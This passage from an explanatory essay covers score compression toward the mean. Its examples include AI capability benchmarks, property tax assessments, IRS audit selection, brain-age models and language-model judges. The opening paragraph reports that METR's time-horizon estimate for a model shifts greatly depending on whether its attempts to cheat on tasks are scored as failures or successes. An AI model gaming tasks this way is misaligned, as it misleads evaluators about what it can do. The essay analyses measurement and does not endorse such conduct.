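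The tests also run out of hard tasks. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With so few long tasks, the scoring rule can greatly change the estimate. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Someone who quoted only the 11.3 hours might well be understating the model's ability, but because of the scoring rule and the shortage of long tasks, not a pull toward the average.

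### Scores that are too high

Several things inflate the scores of strong systems, most obviously memorized answers. During the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with those whose results they don't. They estimated capability to be 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could easily have been chance.

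*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader objection that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that if these five models answered each variant in a family four times, they would get all 16 answers right between 80.5% and 92.4% of the time.

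The stricter standard also separates the models much more. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. It is tempting to conclude that ordinary accuracy had compressed a large difference into a small one. But most of the widening comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds the gap grows only from about 1.5 to 2.0, so anyone who compared the two models' error rates on single tries would already have seen most of it. (Kelly and colleagues say themselves that the widening is expected, since one wrong answer in 16 fails the family.)

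Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain the failures overall. The researchers discarded 115 of 251 families during quality checks, for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. When Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the remaining wrong answers, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. That figure is less reassuring for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave only about 70 of the more than 5,500 wrong answers, so a handful of faulty keys could account for a fair share of its errors.

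A test can report high single-try scores that make every strong system look more dependable than it is, and still understate the best system's lead by compressing the differences between scores.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can also underrate a system if they don't get its best work out of it, for instance because they give it poor tools or too little time to reason. This differs from compression because the loss doesn't have to grow with ability. Kelly and colleagues ran many of their models at both high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra's score on whole families fell by 2.5 points, while the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra's fell by at least 18. A tester who used low effort throughout would have ranked GPT-6.2 Astra below its predecessor, and stretching the scale would not have corrected the order.

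## Who bears the cost of compressed scores?

As the earlier worked example showed, compression harms nobody if people use a single scorer only to rank cases. A clinic with room for 50 urgent patients a week would take the same 50 however much the scores were squeezed toward the average.

A cutoff can be harmless if someone is free to move it. For example, if true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the scorer's R-squared is 0.64, patients truly at 70 will score 62.8 on average. A clinic that wants to catch these patients can find that average from past patients whose true condition it later learned, and set its cutoff there or lower.

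Property tax offers no such freedom, because the assessed value isn't a place in a queue. It determines the bill.

### Scores that set amounts

Assessments are regressive in most of the country, so owners of cheap homes generally pay too much. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) studied how this burden differs by race. They used mortgage records to identify the race and ethnicity of the owners of 6.9 million homes that sold, and compared only homes taxed by the same set of local governments. Assessment ratios were 12.7% higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners taken together. That costs a typical owner in these groups $300 to $390 a year. In a county at the 90th percentile for the size of the gap, ratios were 27% higher for Black owners, which costs them about $790 a year.

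Luck in sale prices complicates the national estimates of regressivity but matters much less here. Sorting homes by price groups the lucky sales at one end, while sorting by the owner's race doesn't, unless one group systematically sells for less. Avenancio-León and Howard checked this using homes that sold more than once. Black sellers got about 2.2% more than white sellers in the same small area, so the true gap is probably a little wider than the measured one.

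Assessors rarely know an owner's race, and the study's findings don't depend on any of them being prejudiced. A best-estimate scorer's errors average zero among homes it can't distinguish, but may not average zero among owners of one race if they tend to live in places where the scorer fails to account for something that affects price. In this study, that was mainly the neighborhood. Assessed values reflected features of the house, such as the number of bathrooms, about as strongly as market prices did, but they reflected the surroundings too weakly. One possible reason is that some assessors apply a single location adjustment to all or much of a city, which overvalues homes in the areas buyers like least. Because American cities are segregated, the error falls unevenly by race. Just over half of the racial gap disappeared when the researchers compared owners within the same few blocks.

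Compression by price alone would produce some racial gap, but probably not one this large. In these data, homes with Black or Hispanic owners were worth about 10% less than the median home. At the slope Berry found nationally, a home worth 10% less has an assessment ratio less than 4% higher. This estimate is rough because the difference in value within a single tax area could be larger. Avenancio-León and Howard also found that among neighborhoods with similar home values, assessment ratios rose with the share of Black residents. A county could therefore correct the average slope on price and still overtax Black owners.

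### Appeals

An owner who thinks an assessment is too high can appeal it. Nobody appeals to have a value raised, so appeals correct only overly high assessments, and only for owners who file.

*A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Pappas, 2025), a study by the Cook County treasurer, examined more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023. Homeowners contested nearly 46% of assessments in the highest-income neighborhoods and less than 11% in the lowest-income ones. Owners of expensive homes are also far more likely to appeal than owners of cheap ones. Some of the recent difference may exist because Chicago's 2021 reassessment had already lowered many values in poorer areas, leaving owners there with less to contest.

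Appeals raised tax bills by nearly 10% in the poorest neighborhoods and by about 5% in the richest. Businesses caused much of the increase everywhere by winning nearly 90% of the total reduction in assessed value, which shifted tax onto homeowners. Relative to the richest neighborhoods, the poorest paid about 5% more than they would have without appeals. This small added cost fits the earlier finding that appeals made Cook County's assessments only slightly more regressive.

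Appeals also differ by race among close neighbors. In Cook County records from 2002 to 2015, Avenancio-León and Howard found that Black owners were slightly less likely to appeal than white owners on the same few blocks. When they appealed, they won 2.2 percentage points less often and got slightly smaller reductions. One year of appeals widened the racial gap by only 0.2 points. The researchers multiply this by 14, the median number of years an owner stays, and suggest that appeals could explain about half of the gap between neighbors.

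That may be too much. Pappas explains that a successful appeal lowers a home's assessed value only until the next reassessment, normally within three years, so the reductions may not accumulate for 14 years. But Avenancio-León and Howard also found that a given home's assessed value rises faster while its owner is Black or Hispanic than while its owner is white, so some disparity does seem to accumulate, whether or not appeals cause it.

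### Foreclosures in Detroit

A few hundred dollars a year, which is only an annoyance to some owners, is a disaster for others. From 2011 to 2015, Wayne County foreclosed on about 100,000 Detroit properties, roughly a quarter of the city's total, for unpaid property tax. In *Taxed Out*, Atuahene and Berry (2019) tried to estimate how many of those foreclosures would not have happened if the city had kept assessments within the Michigan constitution's cap of half of market value.

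The study followed 4,195 homes sold to non-investors between 2009 and 2013. On average, the city valued homes that sold for $8,000 to $10,000 at $56,000, and homes that sold for $100,000 to $125,000 at about $89,000. Between those two groups, the city's valuation rose by only about 32 cents for each extra dollar of price.

One owner, referred to as Mrs. C, bought a fire-damaged house for $18,000 in 2011. The city taxed it as if it were worth about $74,000. She didn't know that she could appeal, or that her income was low enough to exempt her from the tax altogether. The county eventually took the house.

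Atuahene and Berry compared homes in the same neighborhood that sold in the same year and adjusted for price, because cheap homes might go into foreclosure more often for other reasons, such as their owners' unstable incomes. Homes with higher assessment ratios were still more likely to end in foreclosure. This also held among very cheap homes that sold for exactly the same amount, although that sample was small and the evidence weaker. They estimate that legal assessments would have lowered the foreclosure rate from 26.2% to 23.8%, so that excessive assessments caused about a tenth of the foreclosures. They put the share at a quarter among the cheapest fifth of homes.

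The figure for the cheapest homes is less secure than the overall one. The same simulation lowers the foreclosure rate by more than three points among the most expensive fifth of homes, few of which had much excess to remove. The model evidently doesn't fit every price group well, and poor fit may also explain some of the 11-point fall among the cheapest homes. The UChicago News article *Inflated tax assessments spurred historic Detroit foreclosures, study finds* quotes Berry applying the 10% to the whole city, for a total of 10,000 properties. *Taxed Out* makes a more careful claim, since its sample excludes vacant lots, businesses and homes that investors bought.

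Detroit's valuations were flat partly because they had lagged behind the collapse in prices. In *Assessment Inequity in a Declining Housing Market*, Hodge, Skidmore and colleagues (2013) suggest that the city may also have wanted to protect its revenue. Assessing at the legal ratio would have cut tax on the homes that sold in 2009 from $18.4 million to less than $4.2 million. The assessment division had also shrunk from 90 employees to 36, and had few ordinary sales to compare homes with. These causes aren't regression toward the mean, but the cause doesn't change the bill for an owner taxed on $56,000 for a $9,000 house.

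### Cutoffs on the true scale

Now suppose the clinic must refer every patient truly at 70 or above but can apply the rule only to scores. It misses 57% of patients truly at 80, as calculated earlier. It misses 82% of all patients truly above 70, because most of them are only just above 70.

A cutoff of 70 produces the fewest total errors. A patient scored 69 by a calibrated scorer is more likely to be below 70 than above it, so referring them is more often wrong than right. The cutoff is therefore correct if a missed case is as bad as a needless referral, but in triage a missed case is usually much worse.

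Patients with score $s$ have true values that scatter around $s$ with a standard deviation of 6. If missing a case costs $k$ times as much as a false alarm, the clinic should refer a patient whenever

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - 70}{6}\right) > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, so the left side is the chance that the patient is truly above 70.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cutoff | Share of all patients referred | Misses among patients truly above 70 | Misses among patients truly at 80 |
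|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.6% | 82% | 57% |
| 4 | 65.0 | 3.1% | 49% | 19% |
| 9 | 62.3 | 6.2% | 30% | 8% |
| 99 | 56.0 | 22.5% | 4% | 0.3% |

Only 2.3% of patients are truly above 70, so at nine to one the clinic already refers nearly three times as many people as it would with perfect information. The formula also weights every miss equally. If missing a patient at 80 is worse than missing one at 71, the best cutoff is even lower.

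Rating every case too high has much the same effect as lowering the cutoff. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier missed few emergencies for this reason, and the people harmed were those sent to urgent care without needing it. A scorer that compresses scores without inflating them harms the sickest patients instead.

AI developers' safety policies often contain thresholds of this kind. A policy may require stronger safeguards for any model with a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The threshold concerns what the model can actually do, but the decision depends largely on test results. Suppose each new model is a little more capable than the last, and the tests compress ability as in the worked example. The score would reach 70, on average, only once true ability had reached about 81. Models with true ability between 70 and 81 would probably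 be released with weaker safeguards than the policy intended. A false alarm delays the developer and costs it money, whereas a miss endangers people who had no say in the decision.

It is unclear how well this describes real tests. No developer appears to have published a compression slope for a test of dangerous capabilities, and METR's 50% time horizons probably err in the opposite direction for the strongest models. Developers can also set the trigger well below the dangerous level, which has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. But they can't choose the new cutoff as the clinic did, using thousands of past patients whose true condition it eventually learned. Developers have only a handful of models, and they don't know the true level of danger of any of them.

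### Groups that the scorer reads less well

So far the scorer has had equally good information about everybody. The economist Edmund Phelps asked in 1972 what happens when it doesn't, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed the idea in 1977. Their subject was hiring. An employer wants to pay each applicant what their work is worth, but sees only a test result $y$, which equals the true value plus noise. The employer's best estimate is

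$$S = (1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\, y$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the applicant's group and $\gamma$ is the test's reliability, which here equals R-squared. If the test is noisier for one group, the employer gives that group's results less weight and relies more on the group average. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, because it needs no dislike of the group, only a difference in information.

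Aigner and Cain pointed out that if the two groups have the same true average, they also get the same average pay. To explain a difference in average pay, they assumed that employers dislike risk and so offer less to applicants they are unsure about. But the difference in information can by itself lead to different pay for individuals with the same true value. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true values, again with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but the scorer's R-squared is 0.81 for one and 0.49 for the other.

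| | R-squared 0.81 | R-squared 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a case truly at 80 | 74.3 | 64.7 |
| Chance that it clears a cutoff of 70 | 86% | 14% |
| Average score of a case truly at 30 | 33.8 | 40.2 |
| Chance that it clears a cutoff of 40 | 6% | 52% |
| Share of the group scored above 70 (truly there: 2.3%) | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Compressed scores badly hurt the strongest students in the group whose work the judge reads less accurately, but they help that group's weak students. If the pass mark is 40, a student in that group who deserves a 30 has an even chance of passing, while an equally weak student from the other group nearly always fails. An average over the whole group would hide both effects.

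Compressed scores also cause harm when both groups are ranked together. If a university admits everyone above 70 from a combined list, it takes about six students from the group scored more accurately for each one from the other, although equally many in each group deserve a place. When a high score is a disadvantage, compression favors the group scored less accurately. For example, dangerous messages would be more likely to get past a safety filter in a language it scores less accurately.

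All of this assumes that the scorer detects when its information is poor and gives it less weight. A scorer that gives every test result the same weight compresses both groups equally. If the groups are the same size, the best single weight is 0.61, and cases truly at 80 score 68.3 on average in either group. The poorly read group's scores scatter more widely, so its cases at 80 now clear the cutoff more often than the other group's, 39% of the time compared with 28%, because random error pushes more of them above it. Evidence that a judge is less reliable for some group therefore doesn't establish that it compresses that group's scores more.

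### Languages and subjects

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same text in different languages. They used Google Translate to translate about 350 English replies by GPT-4o-mini into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about the replies, such as whether each was safe.

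The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges' alphas across languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on the safety of replies about violence, crime and similar subjects. For five of the judges, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 on replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or helped with automated decisions about people.

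The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, whose alpha on those replies was undefined because it apparently gave every one of them the same verdict in every language. It was perfectly consistent and as compressed as a judge can be. Command A, the judge with an alpha of 0.09, came close to this, with verdicts that matched 98.7% of the time. A judge's consistency between languages therefore doesn't show whether its scores are compressed.

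The study does establish that noise varies with the subject and the judge. It can't measure compression, because the verdicts were yes or no and there were no correct answers to check them against. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the translations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work that found judges inconsistent between dialects when identifying toxic text, but that work also leaves open whether the judges compress scores.

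For each language, a proper test would need texts at several levels of seriousness, independent grades from native speakers, and a separate compression slope. The essay audit described earlier covers Portuguese and English, but most of the difference between its slopes could come from the human scores, because only the English essays had two independent graders.

### Tax audits

High earners are the clearest real example of a poorly assessed group. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, on how it chooses whom to audit. They used the results of about 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. The share of people who had understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was highest in the top tenth. Vertical equity would mean that audit rates rise with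 income too. But the IRS was auditing people with low incomes about as often as many high earners, or more often.

The researchers trained several models on these audits and had each one select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time.

| Model | What it predicts | Audits that found no significant error | Tax recovered per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis (similar to the older IRS method) | Chance of an error above $200 | 12.8% | $6.1 billion |
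| Random forest | Chance of an error above $200 | 3.5% | $3.1 billion |
| Random forest | Size of the error | 23.3% | $10.2 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | Size of the error | 0% | $29.4 billion |

The random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, was much better at finding people who had made errors. It selected almost entirely people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. Black and colleagues suggest that high earners' errors are harder to predict. High earners misreport more often as a group, but if the model can't distinguish those who did from those who didn't, it gives them all a fairly high probability of error and none of them a very high one. The few audits then go to people with simpler returns, whose errors are nearly certain. In this case, compressed scores benefit the worst tax cheats among high earners, who would rank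 highest for audit if the model could identify them.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it separately from a simpler one: the $200 rule treats a $300 mistake and a $300,000 evasion the same. When the researchers had the model predict amounts instead, audits moved back toward high earners and recovered more than three times as much tax. The model used no new information about anyone, so the change in what it predicted mattered a great deal. The random audits used as the reference also miss some evasion by high earners, so they probably understate how much tax that group owes.

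Predicting amounts shifted part of the burden to honest taxpayers. At about 1.1 million audits a year, the increase in the share that found nothing means roughly 220,000 more people went through an audit that found nothing. Standard fairness constraints did worse. Requiring the model to catch the same share of offenders at every income level cut the tax recovered to $0.7 billion. Forbidding audit rates to fall as income rose cost only about $50 million, but left most of the evasion by top earners unaddressed.

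Audit costs can also cancel the benefit of predicting how much tax is unpaid. The IRS audits many low earners by letter but sends examiners to see high earners, so an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When the researchers gave each model a budget of $125 million and chose the audits with the highest return per dollar, nearly all of them fell on people with low incomes, even when the model predicted amounts. Part of that return comes from people who never reply, because the IRS treats an unanswered letter as an admission that the tax is owed.

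## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

The simplest correction is to stretch the scores away from their average. In the earlier worked example, true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the scorer has a compression slope of 0.64. Multiplying each score's distance from 50 by a factor $b$ multiplies the slope by $b$ as well, and the average squared error becomes

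$$36 + 64\,(b-1)^2$$

The 36 comes from the scorer's missing information, and the second term is the price of the stretch.

| Stretch factor | Compression slope | Typical error (root mean square) | Average score of cases truly at 80 | Average true value of cases scored 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.64 | 6.0 | 69.2 | 80 |
| 1.10 | 0.70 | 6.05 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 6.3 | 74 | 74 |
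| 1.56 | 1 | 7.5 | 80 | 69.2 |

Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.25 spreads them as widely as the true values and adds only 0.3 points to the typical error. Stretching them further, to a slope of 1, adds another 1.2 points and leaves the scores poorly calibrated, since cases scored 80 then have an average true value of 69.2. A small stretch adds little error because the added error grows with the square of the stretch. Stretching doesn't change the ranking of the cases.

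A clinic that refers everyone above 70 can get the same referrals by moving the cutoff as by stretching the scores. If it refers everyone above 62.8 on the original scores, it refers the same patients as it would after stretching to a slope of 1, and the scores stay calibrated. Stretching makes more sense when the score sets an amount, such as a tax bill.

The overly compressed scorer from the first section had a correlation of 0.8 and a slope of only 0.4. Stretching its scores by a factor of 1.6 raises the slope to 0.64 and lowers the typical error from 6.7 to 6.0. Stretching would not have made most of the essay judges described earlier more accurate, because their scores were already more spread out than a calibrated scorer's would be.

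### Penalizing regressivity during training

In *Fair Property Tax* (November 2026), Acevedo Villena, Lu and two members of the Cook County assessor's staff tried changing how the valuation model learns. They started from the comparison described earlier, in which boosted trees predicted the prices of 38,290 held-out sales more accurately than a linear regression but were more regressive (a PRB of −0.091 against −0.016). They wanted to make the trees less regressive while keeping their accuracy.

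Let $y_i$ be the log of a home's sale price and $e_i$ the error in the predicted log price. The tree model normally minimizes the average of $e_i^2$. One of their methods adds a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, y)^2$$

The covariance is negative when the model overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. The penalty then pushes predictions down for homes that sold for less than the geometric average price and up for the others. $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

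Their other method has no explicit penalty on the slope. It gives more weight to errors on very cheap and very expensive homes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1 + \rho\,(y_i - \bar{y})^2\right] e_i^2$$

Suppose a home's recorded features fit either an ordinary price or a very high one. The usual model predicts something in between. The weights penalize missing the very high price more than missing the ordinary one, so the prediction moves toward the high price.

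The researchers chose $\rho$ using earlier sales and limited how much accuracy they would give up. They also tried simply stretching the predictions by 2.7% around the average log price, without retraining.

| | No correction | Covariance penalty | Weighted loss | 2.7% stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRB, held-out sales | −0.088 | −0.066 | −0.045 | −0.066 |
| PRB, 2025 sales | −0.103 | −0.079 | −0.062 | −0.081 |
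| VEI, held-out sales | −26.2% | −18.6% | −12.6% | −19.1% |
| Change in log-price error, held-out sales | – | +0.2% | +3.1% | less than +0.1% |

(The uncorrected PRB is −0.088 here instead of −0.091 because custom training objectives run through a slightly different part of the software.)

The weighted loss reduced the size of the PRB by 49% on the held-out sales and 39% on 26,641 sales from 2025, but raised the error in log prices by 3.1% and 1.7%, respectively. On the held-out sales, the share of variation in dollar prices that the model explained rose from 0.893 to 0.897, but this isn't evidence of a better model. All the versions valued the typical home several percent below its price, and the gain shrank or reversed once the researchers adjusted for that.

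The correction halved the PRB but reduced compression by less than half. In cross-validation on the earlier sales, the same setting raised the compression slope on the log scale from about 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the change in the PRB could also come from the extra prediction error, since random error in valuations can make them look less regressive on that measure. Most of the improvement is probably real, though, because the PRD and MKI, which random error doesn't improve, moved 30% and 39% of the way toward their fair values.

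Even with the weighted loss, the model still valued the typical home among the cheapest thirtieth of the held-out sales at 1.53 times its price. Some of those homes must have sold below their true value, which exaggerates the figure, but bargains alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Stronger corrections can produce excellent statistics even when the model misvalues some homes. With $\rho$ about ten times higher, the weighted loss brought the PRB on 2025 sales to 0.000, a perfect result. But the model still overvalued the cheapest homes, and it now substantially undervalued some lower- and middle-priced ones.

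### Does the training penalty beat a simple stretch?

At moderate strength, the covariance penalty did hardly better than the 2.7% stretch, which takes one line of code. *Fair Property Tax* proves that for a linear model with fixed inputs, the penalty is equivalent to stretching the predictions around their average. When the stretch is small, the slope improves in proportion to it and the error grows with its square, as in the table at the start of this section. Retrained trees mostly didn't improve on a simple stretch in this range, though in principle they could.

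Here too, a stretch strong enough to remove the whole slope (a factor of 1.16) raised the average error on held-out sales from $75,976 to $87,182.

The weighted loss is more useful because it can change the shape of the errors. Valuation ratios in Cook County don't fall in a straight line as prices rise, and stretching preserves that curve. The weighted loss removed about 15% of the curvature on held-out sales. Combining it with the 2.7% stretch reduced the PRB by 73% on the held-out sales and by 60% on the 2025 sales.

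The researchers repeated the comparison in eight other counties, including those around Philadelphia, Phoenix, Seattle and Miami, using data from a commercial vendor. They set each correction to reduce the log-ratio slope by a quarter in cross-validation, then tested it on 2025 sales.

| Correction | Median reduction in PRB (range) | Median rise in log-price error (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance penalty | 62% (41% to 73%) | 1.2% (0.2% to 1.8%) |
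| Weighted loss | 64% (49% to 92%) | 2.9% (1.0% to 11.1%) |
| Simple stretch | 53% (39% to 74%) | 0.8% (0.2% to 1.1%) |

Regressivity fell and log-price error rose in every county. The stretch reduced regressivity somewhat less and raised error somewhat less. The test wasn't entirely blind, because the researchers added a filter for implausible sales after first looking at the 2025 results. The filter removed at most 0.33% of records in any county, but in Maricopa County it raised the share of price variation explained from 0.297 to 0.858. That increase reflects the quality of commercial property data more than the effect of the corrections.

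All of these methods adjust the countywide relationship between errors and prices, so they can make valuations worse in some areas. In Cook County's five cheapest townships, the typical valuation ratio on held-out sales was already 2.5% below the county's, and the weighted loss pushed it to 6.7% below. Cheap homes in the county were overvalued on average, but the typical home in those townships was not, and a correction based on price alone treats both groups the same way.

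A model with zero covariance, and so no measured slope, would also overstate the true differences between homes, because luck in sale prices makes even perfect valuations look regressive. Nobody knows how much of Cook County's remaining slope comes from this luck. The published results also come from a research copy of the county's model and don't include the later adjustments that produce actual assessments.

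### Separate models for cheap and expensive homes

*Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, by Candogan, Han and Lu, instead splits the same county's homes into three or five segments by the previous year's assessed value and fits the county's model separately in each. The model then pulls its estimate for a home with uncertain features toward the segment's average rather than the county's.

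With hard boundaries between segments, two nearly identical homes could get quite different values. The researchers therefore blend the models, giving the most weight to the home's own segment and rapidly less to segments further away.

With five blended segments, the share of price variation explained on the test set rose from 0.829 to 0.855. On a measure that compares the assessment ratios of cheaper and more expensive homes, unfairness fell to 13% of the original model's. These results probably overstate the benefit of such a small change. The researchers tuned the segment boundaries and the blending for the best result on the test set. They also measured fairness on homes that sold in 2021, and their final models had probably trained on many of those sales.

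Even taken at face value, the method mostly shifted error from some homes to others. The five-segment model and the original have almost exactly the same total error when every home's distance from a ratio of 1 is added up without extra weight for the extremes. The method also relies on last year's assessments, so if an old value puts a home in the wrong segment, the new model pulls its estimate toward the wrong average, and the mistake can carry over from year to year.

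### Brain age, and corrections that leak the answer

Neuroscientists have been correcting compressed predictions for years. They train a model to predict people's ages from brain scans, then subtract each person's real age from the prediction. A positive gap suggests that the brain looks old for the person's age, and researchers use the gap as a marker of brain health. Compression biases this marker because the model overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people. A disease that is common in old age would therefore appear to be associated with younger-looking brains.

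One correction undoes the compression directly. If people of age $x$ have an average predicted age of $\alpha x + \beta$, the corrected version of a prediction $\hat{y}$ is

$$\frac{\hat{y} - \beta}{\alpha}$$

This is the full stretch to a slope of 1, and it reduces accuracy by the same amount. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) uses it to remove the link between the gap and age. But the study is mainly about predicting age accurately, so it reports its results without the correction.

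Other researchers have built the correction into the regression. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) describes a method that, on one set of scans, overestimated the ages of the youngest quarter of people by 3.8 years and underestimated those of the oldest quarter by 0.2 years. Most methods in the comparison were off by 7 to 10 years at both ends. The paper acknowledges that its method can have a larger root-mean-square error, as we would expect when predictions are stretched away from the mean.

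A more popular correction uses each person's real age. de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, give an example of the formula:

$$\text{corrected age} = \hat{y} + \big[x - (\alpha x + \beta)\big]$$

This correction is flawed because it uses $x$, the answer the model is supposed to predict. If the scans contained no information about age and the model predicted 64 for everybody, $\alpha$ would be 0 and $\beta$ would be 64. The corrected age would then be $64 + x - 64 = x$, so a useless model would appear to predict every person's age perfectly.

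De Lange and colleagues made their brain-age models worse by randomly shuffling some people's ages, and report that accuracy generally looks high after the correction even when a model is poor. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* cites a proof by Butler and colleagues that the correlation between real age and corrected predicted age never falls below about 0.87, even if the scans have nothing to do with age.

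Some papers still report corrected figures as measures of performance. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, the correction raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92 across 179 people and lowered the average error from 1.55 to 1.41 years. The study also gives the uncorrected figures, which are the right ones for judging the model. A review, *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, warns that some corrections inflate R-squared.

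The formula still suits its original purpose, which is comparing patients with healthy people of the same age. Researchers know everyone's real age, so they can use the formula to stop age from distorting the comparison. A triage system doesn't know how sick a patient really is, and an assessor doesn't know what an unsold home would fetch, so they can only use corrections that start from the score.

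### Modeling the noise in the inputs

Ting, whose work on stars explained how noisy inputs cause compression, also proposes a remedy called LatentNN. An ordinary neural network treats each recorded input as exact. LatentNN treats the true input as another unknown, and estimates it for every training example while it learns the relationship $f$ between inputs and outputs. In the simplest case it minimizes

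$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - z_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y_i - f(z_i))^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the recorded input, $z_i$ the estimate of the true input, $y_i$ the label, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the sizes of the measurement errors in each. The first term stops the estimates from wandering far from what the instrument recorded. The second requires all of them to fit a single relationship. Statisticians have long done this for straight lines, and Ting extends it to neural networks.

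In tests on simulated data and stellar spectra, LatentNN reduced the compression over a range of noise levels. Ting says it works best when the measurement errors are less than about half the true range of the data. It also requires a good estimate of how large the errors are. Astronomers usually have one, but nobody can state the measurement error of an essay or a patient's description of chest pain.

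Recovering the true relationship also doesn't make predictions for new cases more accurate, because their inputs are still noisy. If the noise is half as large as the true spread, an ordinary model has a compression slope of 0.8. Applying the true relationship to the same noisy inputs gives a slope of 1 but raises the typical error by about 12%. If the noise is as large as the true spread, the error rises by 41%. An astronomer should therefore use the true relationship to study the physical law, but the ordinary model to make the best guess about a single star.

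### Reading more of a language model's judgment

A language-model judge assigns a probability to every grade on the scale but usually reports only the most likely one. Suppose it gives an excellent reply a 55% chance of being a 4 and a 45% chance of being a 5, and gives a good reply a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 5. Both replies get a 4. Averaging the grades by their probabilities preserves the difference, giving 4.45 for the excellent reply and 4.10 for the good one.

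Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with GPT-4o and three smaller open models, using pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. Using the average grade identified the better reply more often than using the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated each reply separately from 1 to 9, without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. The small Llama model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

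Most of the gain from using the average grade instead of the most likely one came from ties. GPT-4o gave both replies the same most likely grade in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average grade was higher for the better reply 72% of the time. Offering 99 grades instead of 9 didn't improve results from the most likely grade, and ties became slightly more common.

Asking the judge to reason before grading often made things worse. After writing out its reasoning, GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on one or two grades, and the standard deviation of its grades fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so averaging the grades by their probabilities could recover little. Newer judges that always reason before answering may gain less from this method. Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities, but they can be approximated by asking the same question many times.

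Wang and colleagues measured how often judges picked the better reply, not how much they compressed their grades. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities, could even increase compression. If a reply has a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being a 4, the usual method gives it the most likely grade, 5, while averaging gives it 4.6. Averaging ranks replies better, but if the judge's probabilities are right, the average is also a best estimate, so it is compressed toward the mean.

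For rating danger, it may be better to use the judge's probabilities for each grade than to reduce them to one grade. If a judge gives a message a 70% chance of being harmless (1) and a 30% chance of being extremely dangerous (5), the most likely grade is 1 and the average is 2.2, both too low to cause alarm. But if missing a dangerous message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. This works only if the probabilities are roughly accurate, which someone has to check against real cases.

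### Anchoring a judge to human grades

Human-graded cases can show how a judge's scale differs from people's. Including some in the prompt partly corrected GPT-5's scoring of the clock drawings. One can instead fit a correction to the scores afterward, but the result depends on which variable the regression predicts. Predicting human grades from the judge's scores gives the smallest error but usually compresses the grades further, as it did for the Brazilian essays. Undoing the compression requires regressing the judge's scores on the human grades and dividing by the slope.

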